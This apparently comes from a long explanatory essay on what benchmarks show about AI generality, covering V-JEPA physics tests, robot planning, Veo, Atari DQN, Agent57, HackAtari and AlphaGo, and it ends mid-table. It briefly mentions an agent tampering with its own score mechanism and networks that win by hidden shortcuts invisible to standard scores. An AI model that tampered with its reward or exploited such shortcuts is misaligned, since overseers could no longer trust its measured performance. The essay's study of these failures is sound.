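V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks, although the researchers had to question the language models in words instead of measuring their prediction error. V-JEPA was not trained on the tests, and versions trained on only 128 hours of video still did better than chance on IntPhys.

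Performance varied widely between kinds of physics, which the averages don't show. Garrido and colleagues compared five trained networks with twenty untrained ones, because some of the benchmarks contain visual differences that reveal the answer. The trained networks did much better on object permanence, the principle that hidden things continue to exist. On solidity, the principle that objects cannot pass through one another, they showed no significant advantage on either GRASP or InfLevel. For each model and property, the researchers chose the amount of earlier video that gave the highest score, so these results are the best that each model could achieve.

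### A ball, a brick and four videos

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that disappear from view for longer. In one item a silver ball rolls down a path. The researchers made four videos of it by varying whether a brick blocks the path and whether the ball changes direction:

| | Ball keeps going straight | Ball changes direction |
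|---|---|---|
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the path | Impossible | Possible |

Suppose the item had only the two videos without a brick. A network that had learned only that moving things keep moving in a straight line would make a small error on the straight path and a large one on the bend, so it would choose correctly every time without having learned that objects are solid. With all four videos, the same network gets the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, so it scores 50%. A network that used the opposite shortcut, treating any change of direction as normal, would also score 50%. To get both pairs right, a network has to connect the ball's path with the presence of the brick.

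Even with this design, a network could still rely on shortcuts. A single frame of a ball half inside a brick looks odd whatever came before it, so the network might react to the strange picture without predicting the collision. It might also have learned that balls bounce off bricks but nothing about other solid objects. One item can't rule this out, so the benchmark contains 344 different scenes.

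The first V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the old benchmark but 53.8% on the main part of the new one. V-JEPA 2 did best of the eight models Bordes and colleagues tested, with 57.5%. The best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. People scored 96.4%, even though they had to judge each video without comparing it to the other in its pair.

Those model scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. They tested each model only once on a separate set of 344 videos (172 pairs). V-JEPA 2 got 97 pairs right (56.4%), where guessing would average 86. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence of any skill on the hardest scenes.

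The old result had some value, since untrained networks could not reproduce it. But what V-JEPA had learned about objects in simple scenes mostly did not carry over to complicated ones. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores do not show how a model from late 2026 would do.

### Robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories

A video shows what happened, but usually not what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. To use V-JEPA 2 for control, Assran and colleagues therefore had to add information about actions. They took just under 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm remotely. The recordings included failures, and the team used no labels for the task or for success. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor to estimate the code for the next frame from the current frame and the arm's movement.

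Planning then works by trial and error inside the model. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup held in the gripper. The program samples 800 possible movements, predicts the code that would follow each one, and measures how far each prediction is from the code of the goal picture. It does this for ten rounds, sampling each new round around the best movements from the last, and the arm carries out the best movement found. Then the camera takes a new picture and the process repeats. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan.

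The team tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings, though with the same type of arm. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that imitates recorded actions and had trained on far more robot data. Each score combines ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
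| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These are good results for so little robot data, and they come from real hardware, where a wrong prediction can make the robot drop a cup. But the robot needed a good deal of help. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. For picking and placing, they supplied two intermediate pictures as well as the final one, and fixed in advance when the program should switch between them. The box scores also look odd, because a robot has to grip a box before it can place it. The extra pictures may explain this, but with only 20 trials per task, it could easily be chance.

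V-JEPA 2.1 grasped a cup more often than its predecessor in a new set of trials. Mur-Labadia and colleagues reported success rates of 60% for the old model, 70% for the new one with the same planning settings, and 80% when the new one planned eight movements ahead. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the full improvement is two more successful grasps. A more informative result is that planning further ahead helped the new model but made the old one worse. Small errors accumulate when a network predicts from its own predictions, and the new model's codes may slow this. Most of the remaining failures came from the gripper, which closed too early or loosened on the way.

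Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. In the one laboratory where they compared the two models, Cosmos never managed to pick up and place either object, and planning each movement took four minutes. This favors predicting codes over generating video, but the comparison is imperfect because the Cosmos planner was limited to 80 samples a round. *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 review, adds separate support by citing a study in which training to predict, and not training to reconstruct, made a video model's codes useful for choosing actions.

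### Tasks nobody trained Veo for

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) make the boldest recent claim, that video models are becoming general-purpose systems for vision, much as language models did for text. They tested the video model Veo 3 "zero-shot", meaning that they gave it only a picture and an instruction, with no further training. In one test, they gave Veo an image of a maze and told it to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one, then checked whether the circle went through a wall in the resulting video.

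"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" informally tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, twelve times each, and measured performance more carefully on seven. The tasks included outlining objects, removing backgrounds, completing symmetrical patterns and showing how to roll a burrito. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes of five by five squares, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier.

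That 78% is the share of mazes that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. If every maze were equally hard, a 14% success rate per attempt would produce this result, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. The rate per attempt could be as high as 78% if the model solved some mazes every time and never solved the rest. Wiedemer and colleagues used an even looser standard in the informal tests, where they counted any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had the ability, so one good video in twelve was enough.

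Some of the skill may also come from a language model rather than the video model. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite instructions before Veo receives them, and the researchers think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a language model could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the maze result is more convincing evidence of Veo's own skill.

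Veo's first-attempt success rate on random symmetrical patterns was 64 percentage points higher with the best-worded instruction than with the worst. Veo also outlined objects more accurately when the instruction asked for a green background instead of a white one, possibly because green screens are so common in film. A task that Veo was "never trained for" may therefore still resemble its training data. Nobody trained Veo specifically to separate objects from their backgrounds, but its training data probably contained a lot of footage made for that purpose.

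Even so, one network did all these things with the same weights. Specialised programs are still better at outlining objects and finding edges, but each can do only the one task it was built for.

### Convincing pictures with the wrong physics

Wiedemer and colleagues showed videos of floating and burning objects but left the measurement of physics to other benchmarks. One of these is Physics-IQ, which *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced to test whether video models discover physical laws or only produce realistic pictures. Three of its creators also worked on the Veo paper. The researchers ran 66 real experiments twice each, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck, and filmed them from three angles. A model receives the start of a video and generates the next five seconds. A program compares where, when and how much things move in the generated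 video and in the real one.

The original study found that how realistic a model's videos looked had little to do with how accurate their physics was. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later found mistakes in the benchmark. About a third of the written descriptions were unclear or wrong, and nearly 30% of the recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After correcting these mistakes, they tested six newer models. The best, Grok Imagine Video, scored 34.8 out of 100, and the worst scored 25.3. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the real one as closely as a second take of the same experiment does.

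A score of 35 does not mean that a model gets 35% of physics right, because the comparison also penalises a generated video in which the ball bounces in a different but equally possible way. The score depends partly on things other than physics. OpenAI's Sora 2 went from 15.7 to 26.5 when the researchers rewrote the instructions, largely because the camera stopped moving about. With the old instructions, its score had fallen from 40.6 in October 2025, when it was new, to 16.0 by December, so the October score was no longer accurate for the product. The six models did not include Veo or Gemini Omni, so the results neither confirm nor refute Google's claims about those.

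Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning more directly in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, using a benchmark called MME-CoF. The models showed promise on tasks that needed only a few seconds of consistent movement, but were weak at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. The researchers concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. This fits with Veo's maze results, since a model may sometimes find a path long before it can do so reliably.

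### Prediction supplies no goals

The third of the first four steps from a score to a danger has the strongest support here because Veo 3, unlike the 2012 network, is a single system that does many tasks. The first step, from score to skill, holds for object permanence in simple scenes and for some movements of a robot arm, but the evidence on solidity is poor. The second step has the weakest support because more complicated scenes, different wording or a moved camera can greatly reduce performance. The robot trials give the fourth step some support in the physical world, but only on a table top with one arm, a few objects and a person choosing the pictures.

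None of this gives the system a goal. In its first stage of training, V-JEPA 2 processes finished recordings. Its output can't change what happens in them, so it gets no practice at steering events. In the robot trials, the goal was a picture supplied from outside the system. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026), which experiments with the same system, describes the planner as scoring each possible action by a task-specific measure, usually the distance to a goal. If the picture showed a cup on the floor instead of on a table, the same planner, using the same network, would search for actions that put the cup on the floor.

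A better predictor is still relevant to danger because it helps a planner achieve whatever goal the planner is given. Training on a game score, by contrast, gives a system something to pursue from the start.

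## Atari: one learning method, 49 games

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, then a small company in London, trained a neural network to play Atari video games. The network received the picture on the screen, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and a list of possible joystick moves, but not the rules. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) called this kind of network a deep Q-network, or DQN, and tested it on seven games. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in February 2015 the journal *Nature* published results for an improved version on 49 games.

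The result surprised many people who worked on game-playing programs. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls a widespread view that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games, which many master's theses had "sadly confirmed". The backgammon program TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level two decades earlier by playing against itself, but attempts to repeat this in chess and Go went less well. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead to a wide variety of positions.

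### A value for every joystick move

DQN's input is the last four frames of the game, in grayscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. It needs more than one because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. For each possible move, of which there are 4 to 18 depending on the game, DQN outputs an estimate of how much reward it can expect from now on if it makes that move and plays well afterwards. Researchers write this estimate as Q.

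The program makes the move with the highest number. During training it also makes random moves, at first all the time and later one time in ten, so that it tries things it otherwise wouldn't. In training, the reward is +1 for any gain in score and −1 for any loss, whatever the size. This lets the same settings work in games that award single points and games that award thousands, but DQN can't learn to prefer a large gain to a small one.

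Later rewards count for less. Each decision that passes before a reward arrives multiplies its value by a discount factor γ, which DeepMind set to 0.99. The value that training aims at for a move is:

target = r + γ × max Q⁻(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed the move, s′ is the new situation and a′ stands for each move available there. Q⁻ is the estimate from an older copy of the network, and "max" takes the highest estimate among those moves. So a move's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next move.

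In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0. The program moves left and the ball breaks a brick, so r is 1. In the new situation, the older copy's estimates are 1.5 for moving left, 3.0 for moving right and 1.8 for staying put. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, and the error is 3.97 − 2.0 = 1.97. Training then adjusts the connections to move the estimate part of the way to the target. A step of one tenth would take it to about 2.2. Over millions of such updates, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the later points those moves made possible.

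Earlier combinations of this method with neural networks had often been unstable, so DeepMind used two techniques to stabilize it. One is experience replay, in which the program stores its latest million experiences and trains on small random batches of them. Without replay, it would train on long runs of nearly identical pictures, and a temporary preference for moving left would fill the training data with scenes from the left of the screen. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance fell severely when the team switched replay off.

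The other is the older copy of the network, called the target network. The target depends on the network's own estimates, so if the current network calculated it, each correction would also change the target. The 2015 version instead calculates the target with the older copy, which it keeps fixed and replaces with the current network every 10,000 steps.

### What a score of 1,327% means

Points in different games aren't comparable, so DeepMind rescaled them. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%:

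100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. The result is 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 100 × 399.5 / 30.1, or about 1,327%. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, reprint the scores from *Nature* for all 49 games, including these:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
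|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 122% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 328 | 6% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The largest percentages partly reflect weak human scores. In Video Pinball the tester scored only 6% more points than random play, so the formula divides by a very small gap. Counting games is safer. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games, scored higher than the tester on 23, and reached at least 75% of the tester's level on 29. Writers have described both of the last two counts as human-level play, so some accounts say "almost half" of the games and others say 29.

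A program's score also depends on how the test game begins. In DeepMind's usual test, the program did nothing for a short random time and then played from the normal start. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also gives results for games that started from positions reached by a human player. With these starts, DQN's normalised score fell from 43% to 7% in Alien and from 70% to slightly below random play in Asterix, but stayed above 1,100% in Breakout. DQN's scores therefore seem to reflect real skill in Breakout, but this is doubtful in Asterix. Other laboratories soon added their own test methods, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues raised concerns in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) about how varied these had become.

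DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge because of the way it learns. The player has to explore rooms and collect keys, and may need hundreds of moves to earn any points. Until the score changes, r is always 0 and the target contains only the network's own estimates. Random moves rarely earn points. If a reward required ten exact choices in a row from 18 possible moves, a random player would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real game doesn't require such an exact sequence, but random play still finds rewards too rarely for DQN to learn from them.

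Discounting makes long preparation even harder to learn. DQN makes about 15 decisions a second and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward one minute (900 decisions) away is worth 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001, of its original value. Discounting matters less in Breakout because the next brick is usually only seconds away.

### Why Atari seemed a good test of generality

One of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg, had already worked on a mathematical definition of general intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is a sum over all the environments μ in a set E:

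Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to actions with observations and rewards. E contains every environment whose behavior a computer could calculate and whose total reward is at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
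- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. It halves with every extra bit, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit one has a weight of 1/1,024.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

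Deep Blue would get a very low total, since it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that tries actions and keeps a table of which ones led to reward would rank above it.

Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on many environments but rejects that justification. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to any single figure for general intelligence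 also applies to this total.

In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues cite Legg's and Hutter's work as background to a much more practical test. They built software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977 with more than 500 titles. They wanted games that were varied, interesting enough to resemble problems a program might meet in practice, and designed by somebody else, so that researchers could not shape the test to suit their own methods.

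The Atari test uses many environments, as Legg and Hutter's Υ does, but it averages the results without Υ's weights, so the average isn't an estimate of Υ. In Υ, an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. A typical Atari cartridge holds at least 16,000 bits, so these games would have almost no weight unless they could be compressed enormously.

Bellemare and colleagues also proposed checking for overfitting by adjusting a method on a few games and then testing it on others that had played no part in its design. They used five games for adjustment and 50 for testing. One method that picked out objects on the screen did reasonably well on the five and far worse on the 50. The check can catch a method that suits only a few games, but because the programs still trained on each of the 50 games before the researchers scored them, it doesn't measure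 whether skill learned on one game carries over to another.

DeepMind kept DQN's learning method and settings fixed across the 49 games but trained a fresh network for each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, 2016) describes these networks as separate agents. The network trained on Breakout, for example, had no skill at Pong.

Whether this makes DQN general depends on what counts as the agent. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent starts each environment with no history and may learn while in it. The agent could therefore be the whole learning program, and 49 separate training runs would count as one agent in 49 environments. That is a reasonable basis for Kumaran and Hassabis's claim that DQN was the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" across such varied tasks. But if the agent is the trained network, DQN was 49 agents, each trained on one game. The third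 step in the argument from a score to a danger goes from a method that works on many tasks to one system that does many tasks. That step concerns the trained network, so the Atari result doesn't support it.

### What people concluded in 2015

Demis Hassabis called the result a "first baby step". *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games* (Jacobson, 2015) reports him as saying that DQN could not transfer what it had learned from one situation to the next, something even toddlers can do. Still, he suggested that the program could be used in self-driving cars if it mastered driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto.

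Russell's analysis of DQN was more measured than his remark about a "possessed" baby. He told Quanta Magazine that DQN failed where a player has to think many steps ahead. He explained that people plan with large, abstract actions. He estimated that his trip to the conference where he gave the interview took about 1.3 billion physical actions, but he planned it as booking a flight and taking a taxi. Similarly, a person playing a game decides to unlock a door and then works out how to get the key. A program that has only joystick moves and can't represent unlocking a door may never make progress.

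Russell thought this was one of the two or three hard problems that remained, and he expected a big jump in capability once somebody solved it. His claim is more useful than the one about the baby because he identified what was missing. He added that DQN could not tamper with the mechanism that produced its score, since it could act only inside the game.

The comparison with a baby also depends on how much practice the program had. Quanta Magazine wrote that the network had learned in "a matter of hours". Jacobson reports that Volodymyr Mnih, one of DQN's creators, said the program taught itself over several weeks. In the *Nature* experiments, DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 38 days of continuous play per game, or just over five years for all 49.

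In *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*, Ben Goertzel, a researcher who works on artificial general intelligence, called the Atari work good and solid but no breakthrough. He argued that a method can suit "games of this type" without anyone fitting it to a particular game, and that a convincing demonstration would require new domains as well as new games. The objection is fair because, although outsiders designed the games, all of them have a small flat screen, a joystick and a running score.

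DeepMind partly answered Goertzel within sixteen months. Silver reports that related methods had reached human level on many tasks in a set of three-dimensional mazes and had learned to control simulated bodies. Google had also used a version of DQN to recommend items to users. The methods spread to new domains, but researchers had to modify them and supply a reward each time.

Player.One's *Google DeepMind Atari Demo Is Impressive But AI Doesn't Scare DARPA Roboticist* responded to the result by quoting Gill Pratt, a roboticist at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Pratt saw a "tremendous gap" between what machines could do and what famous people feared, though he thought those fears would be legitimate at some point. He said a robot could recognise a soda bottle without knowing what the bottle was for. The article notes that he was speaking about AI in general, so he was not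 assessing DQN specifically. His view is compatible with Russell's, since both thought important abilities were missing and neither dismissed the danger.

### Frostbite in 924 hours or fifteen minutes

A year later, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the cognitive scientists Lake and colleagues (2016) examined one of DQN's failures in detail, the game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Each jump onto a fresh floe adds a block and earns points. The player must then reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

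The professional tester practiced for about two hours. DQN played for about 924 hours and reused each frame roughly eight times in training, yet it scored below 10% of the tester's level. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%. The version that reached 83% was barely better than random after two hours of play, and it was at only 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231.

Two of the researchers behind the paper tried the game after each watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. Within about five minutes of practice they scored 3,520 and 4,060, close to the tester's average of 4,335. Within 15 to 20 minutes they reached 7,810 and 6,710. These trials were informal, and the scores came from single sessions, whereas the tester's average was over 30 sessions.

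One could object that the comparison is unfair, since an adult already knows that falling into icy water is bad. Kumaran and Hassabis had made a similar point about Breakout, where people already know how balls bounce. DQN had to learn to make sense of pictures as well as to play. This is a serious problem with the comparison for a theory of learning from nothing, but it matters less for the question of general intelligence, because being able to use old knowledge in a new game is a large part of what people mean by the term.

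DQN's very low score on Frostbite may be less informative than its learning speed. Daley and Amato's faster implementation of DQN scored 2,607, about 60% of the human level, compared with 328 in the *Nature* paper. Their changes to the timing of play and training may have helped, or the original run may have been unlucky. Their program still needed the same 200 million frames, so the difference in practice time between DQN and humans remains.

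Learning quickly has since become a separate goal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, includes the milestone of beating novices at half of the Atari games after only 20 minutes of play.

Lake and colleagues also predicted that changing the color of objects or the goal of the game would have "devastating consequences" for a trained network unless it was retrained. Meanwhile, scores on the original games rose quickly.

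### Past the human reference on every game

DeepMind's Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first learning program to score above the human reference on all 57 games in what had become the standard set. It kept DQN's basic idea of learning the value of each move and added remedies for the two weaknesses that had hurt DQN most.

For games like Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 adds a reward for reaching situations unlike those already encountered, so it can learn even while the score is zero. For games where rewards come late, it can use discount factors as high as 0.9999. A reward 900 decisions away then keeps about 91% of its value, compared with 0.01% under DQN's setting. High discount factors make learning unstable in many games, so Agent57 learns 32 strategies with different discount factors and different rewards for novelty. A separate part of the program shifts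 practice towards the strategies scoring highest in the current game.

The number of games on which a program beats the human reference matters more here than its average score. DeepMind's MuZero had a higher average than Agent57, about 5,660% compared with 4,770%, because it scored extremely high on some games. But it beat the human reference on only 51 games and did no better than random play on Venture. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also capped each game's score at 100% before averaging. If a program scores 1,000% on one game and 0% on another, its ordinary average is 500% and its capped average is 50%. On the capped measure, Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero about 90%.

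Agent57 needed up to 5 billion frames per game, or about two and a half years of play, to pass the human reference on 51 games. Skiing, the last game it passed, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. In Skiing, the player learns the result only at the end of a run, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that needs much less practice. In Alien it scored about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored about 3,100 after a billion. Those 200 million frames are still 38 days of play, the same amount DQN had.

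A program that beats the human reference scores may still play worse than the best people. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that those scores may understate what people can achieve, and that programs were still far from perfect play in some games. Even so, Agent57 showed that this kind of learning could handle exploration and long delays. But it learned each game separately, and its creators tested it on the games it had practised, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to other games or performance under altered conditions.

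### Easier games, lower scores

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so a network can estimate the ball's height from the position of that paddle. A network that uses this shortcut can get a perfect score as long as the opponent behaves as usual, and ordinary scores don't reveal the shortcut. Maps of which parts of the picture influence the network's decisions don't reveal it either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a player that follows the ball.

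Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, exposed the shortcut by altering the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball. This should make the game easier, since the opponent has less time to get into position, but a DQN that had been winning by 19 points lost by 15.

The Pong variation belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered versions of 33 games. Earlier tests had mostly made games harder, and a lower score on a harder game doesn't prove that a player had learned the wrong thing. Blüml and colleagues looked mainly for changes that would leave a person's score the same or improve it. They then tested networks trained only on the original games, without any retraining. These are some of the average scores for DQN and for IMPALA, a later method that uses a larger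 network:

| Change | DQN: original | DQN: altered | IMPALA: original | IMPALA: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 92 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Freeway: all the cars stop | 27 | 0 | 33 | 35 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
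| Star Gunner: the mountains disappear | 59,269 | 50,838 | 166,881 | 171,169 |

The Boxing and Breakout results confirm what Lake and colleagues had predicted nine years earlier. Changing a color did not affect how the game should be played, but DQN lost most or all of its skill. This happened even in Breakout, where DeepMind had reported a score of 1,327% and admired the program for digging a tunnel through the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it. However, when the researchers turned all the bricks red, DQN's score did not fall.

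To check that the altered games were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 games and one variation of each. The paper gives 128 participants in one place and 134 in another, or about nine per game. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

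IMPALA held up best among the networks that learned from pixels, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. The paper also reports that IMPALA stayed above human level on average across a larger set of about 30 variations on 17 games. These findings are compatible because IMPALA was far above the human reference in several of the original games and could lose a lot without falling below it. The comparison also favors the network because the human reference comes from experts playing the original games, and people usually score higher on the easier versions.

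Some of the losses are less informative than others. IMPALA's score on Frostbite fell from 281 to 0, but 281 is about 5% of the human level, so IMPALA had little skill to lose. The Kangaroo variation removes the monkeys, which players can punch for points. A network that had learned to score this way might then earn no points. People also had 15 minutes to get used to each variation, while the networks could not learn during the test. None of this explains the collapse in Boxing, where the rules and the available points stayed the same.

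The second step, from a skill to altered tasks, therefore fails for many of these networks, including some with excellent scores. Learning from pixels is only part of the cause. Blüml and colleagues also tested programs that receive a list of on-screen objects and their positions. Color changes hardly affected these programs, but most gameplay changes still did. The best of them, which decide using a readable tree of simple rules, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

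The title makes a claim about "deep reinforcement learning agents" in general, but every program in the study had trained on a single game that always looked and behaved in much the same way. In ordinary Pong, following the opponent's paddle works about as well as following the ball, so learning to follow the ball instead would have done little to raise the network's score.

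## Go and chess: superhuman play, hidden weaknesses and a method that reached mathematics

In 2015 Stuart Russell pointed out that the Atari program failed where a player has to think many steps ahead. Go requires this almost all the time. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰ ways a game could go. For chess, with about 35 legal moves and 80 turns, the same estimate is about 10¹²³.

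DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

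No program can examine 10³⁶⁰ sequences, so AlphaGo used neural networks to reduce the search. Its policy network gave each legal move a probability, which let the program concentrate on a few promising moves. Its value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to follow every line of play to the end.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained these networks in stages:

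1. A policy network learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It picked the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves from won games more likely. It ended up beating the original network in more than 80% of games.
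3. The improved network played millions more games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winners. The team used only one position from each game. When it had trained on whole games, in which successive positions differ by one stone and share the same result, the network had memorised results instead of learning to judge new positions.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on those that look good. It judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a playout, a fast, fairly crude game from that position to the end. The network that imitated people worked better for proposing moves than the stronger one from the second stage. The team thought this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on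 a single best one.

### One round of self-play

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, needed no human games because it used the search itself as a teacher. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with two outputs: a probability p for each move, and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). Its connections start out random, so its first games are nonsense. One round of the loop works like this:

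1. The network proposes. Suppose it gives move A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and rates the position at v = 0.2.
2. The search checks the proposals by running 1,600 simulations. At each point, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + c × p × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move). Q is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, and c is a constant. The second part of the formula favors moves that the network likes or that the search has rarely tried.
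3. The program plays. It chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one, then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. The network trains on the finished game. It adjusts its probabilities towards the search's choices and its values towards the actual result.

The search can favour a different move from the one the network rated highest. Suppose that after 100 simulations it has tried A 60 times with an average value of 0.1, B 30 times with 0.4, and C 10 times with −0.2. If c is 1, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/61 ≈ 0.20, B scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 10/31 ≈ 0.50, and C scores about −0.11. The next simulation therefore tries B, although the network gave A the highest probability. By the end the counts might be 320, 1,200 and 80, or shares of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05.

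Apart from a small penalty on large connection weights, training reduces this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The value z is +1 if the player to move eventually won and −1 if that player lost, and π(a) is the share of simulations that tried move a. If the player won, the first term in the example is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is about 1.12 and would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the network's probabilities exactly matched the search's shares.

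The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to guess straight away what had taken 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but played worse. AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders" only late in training, though human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

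Even the finished network depended heavily on search. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui.

### What DeepMind removed and what it kept

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
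| Training on human games | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-designed Go features | Yes | No | No |
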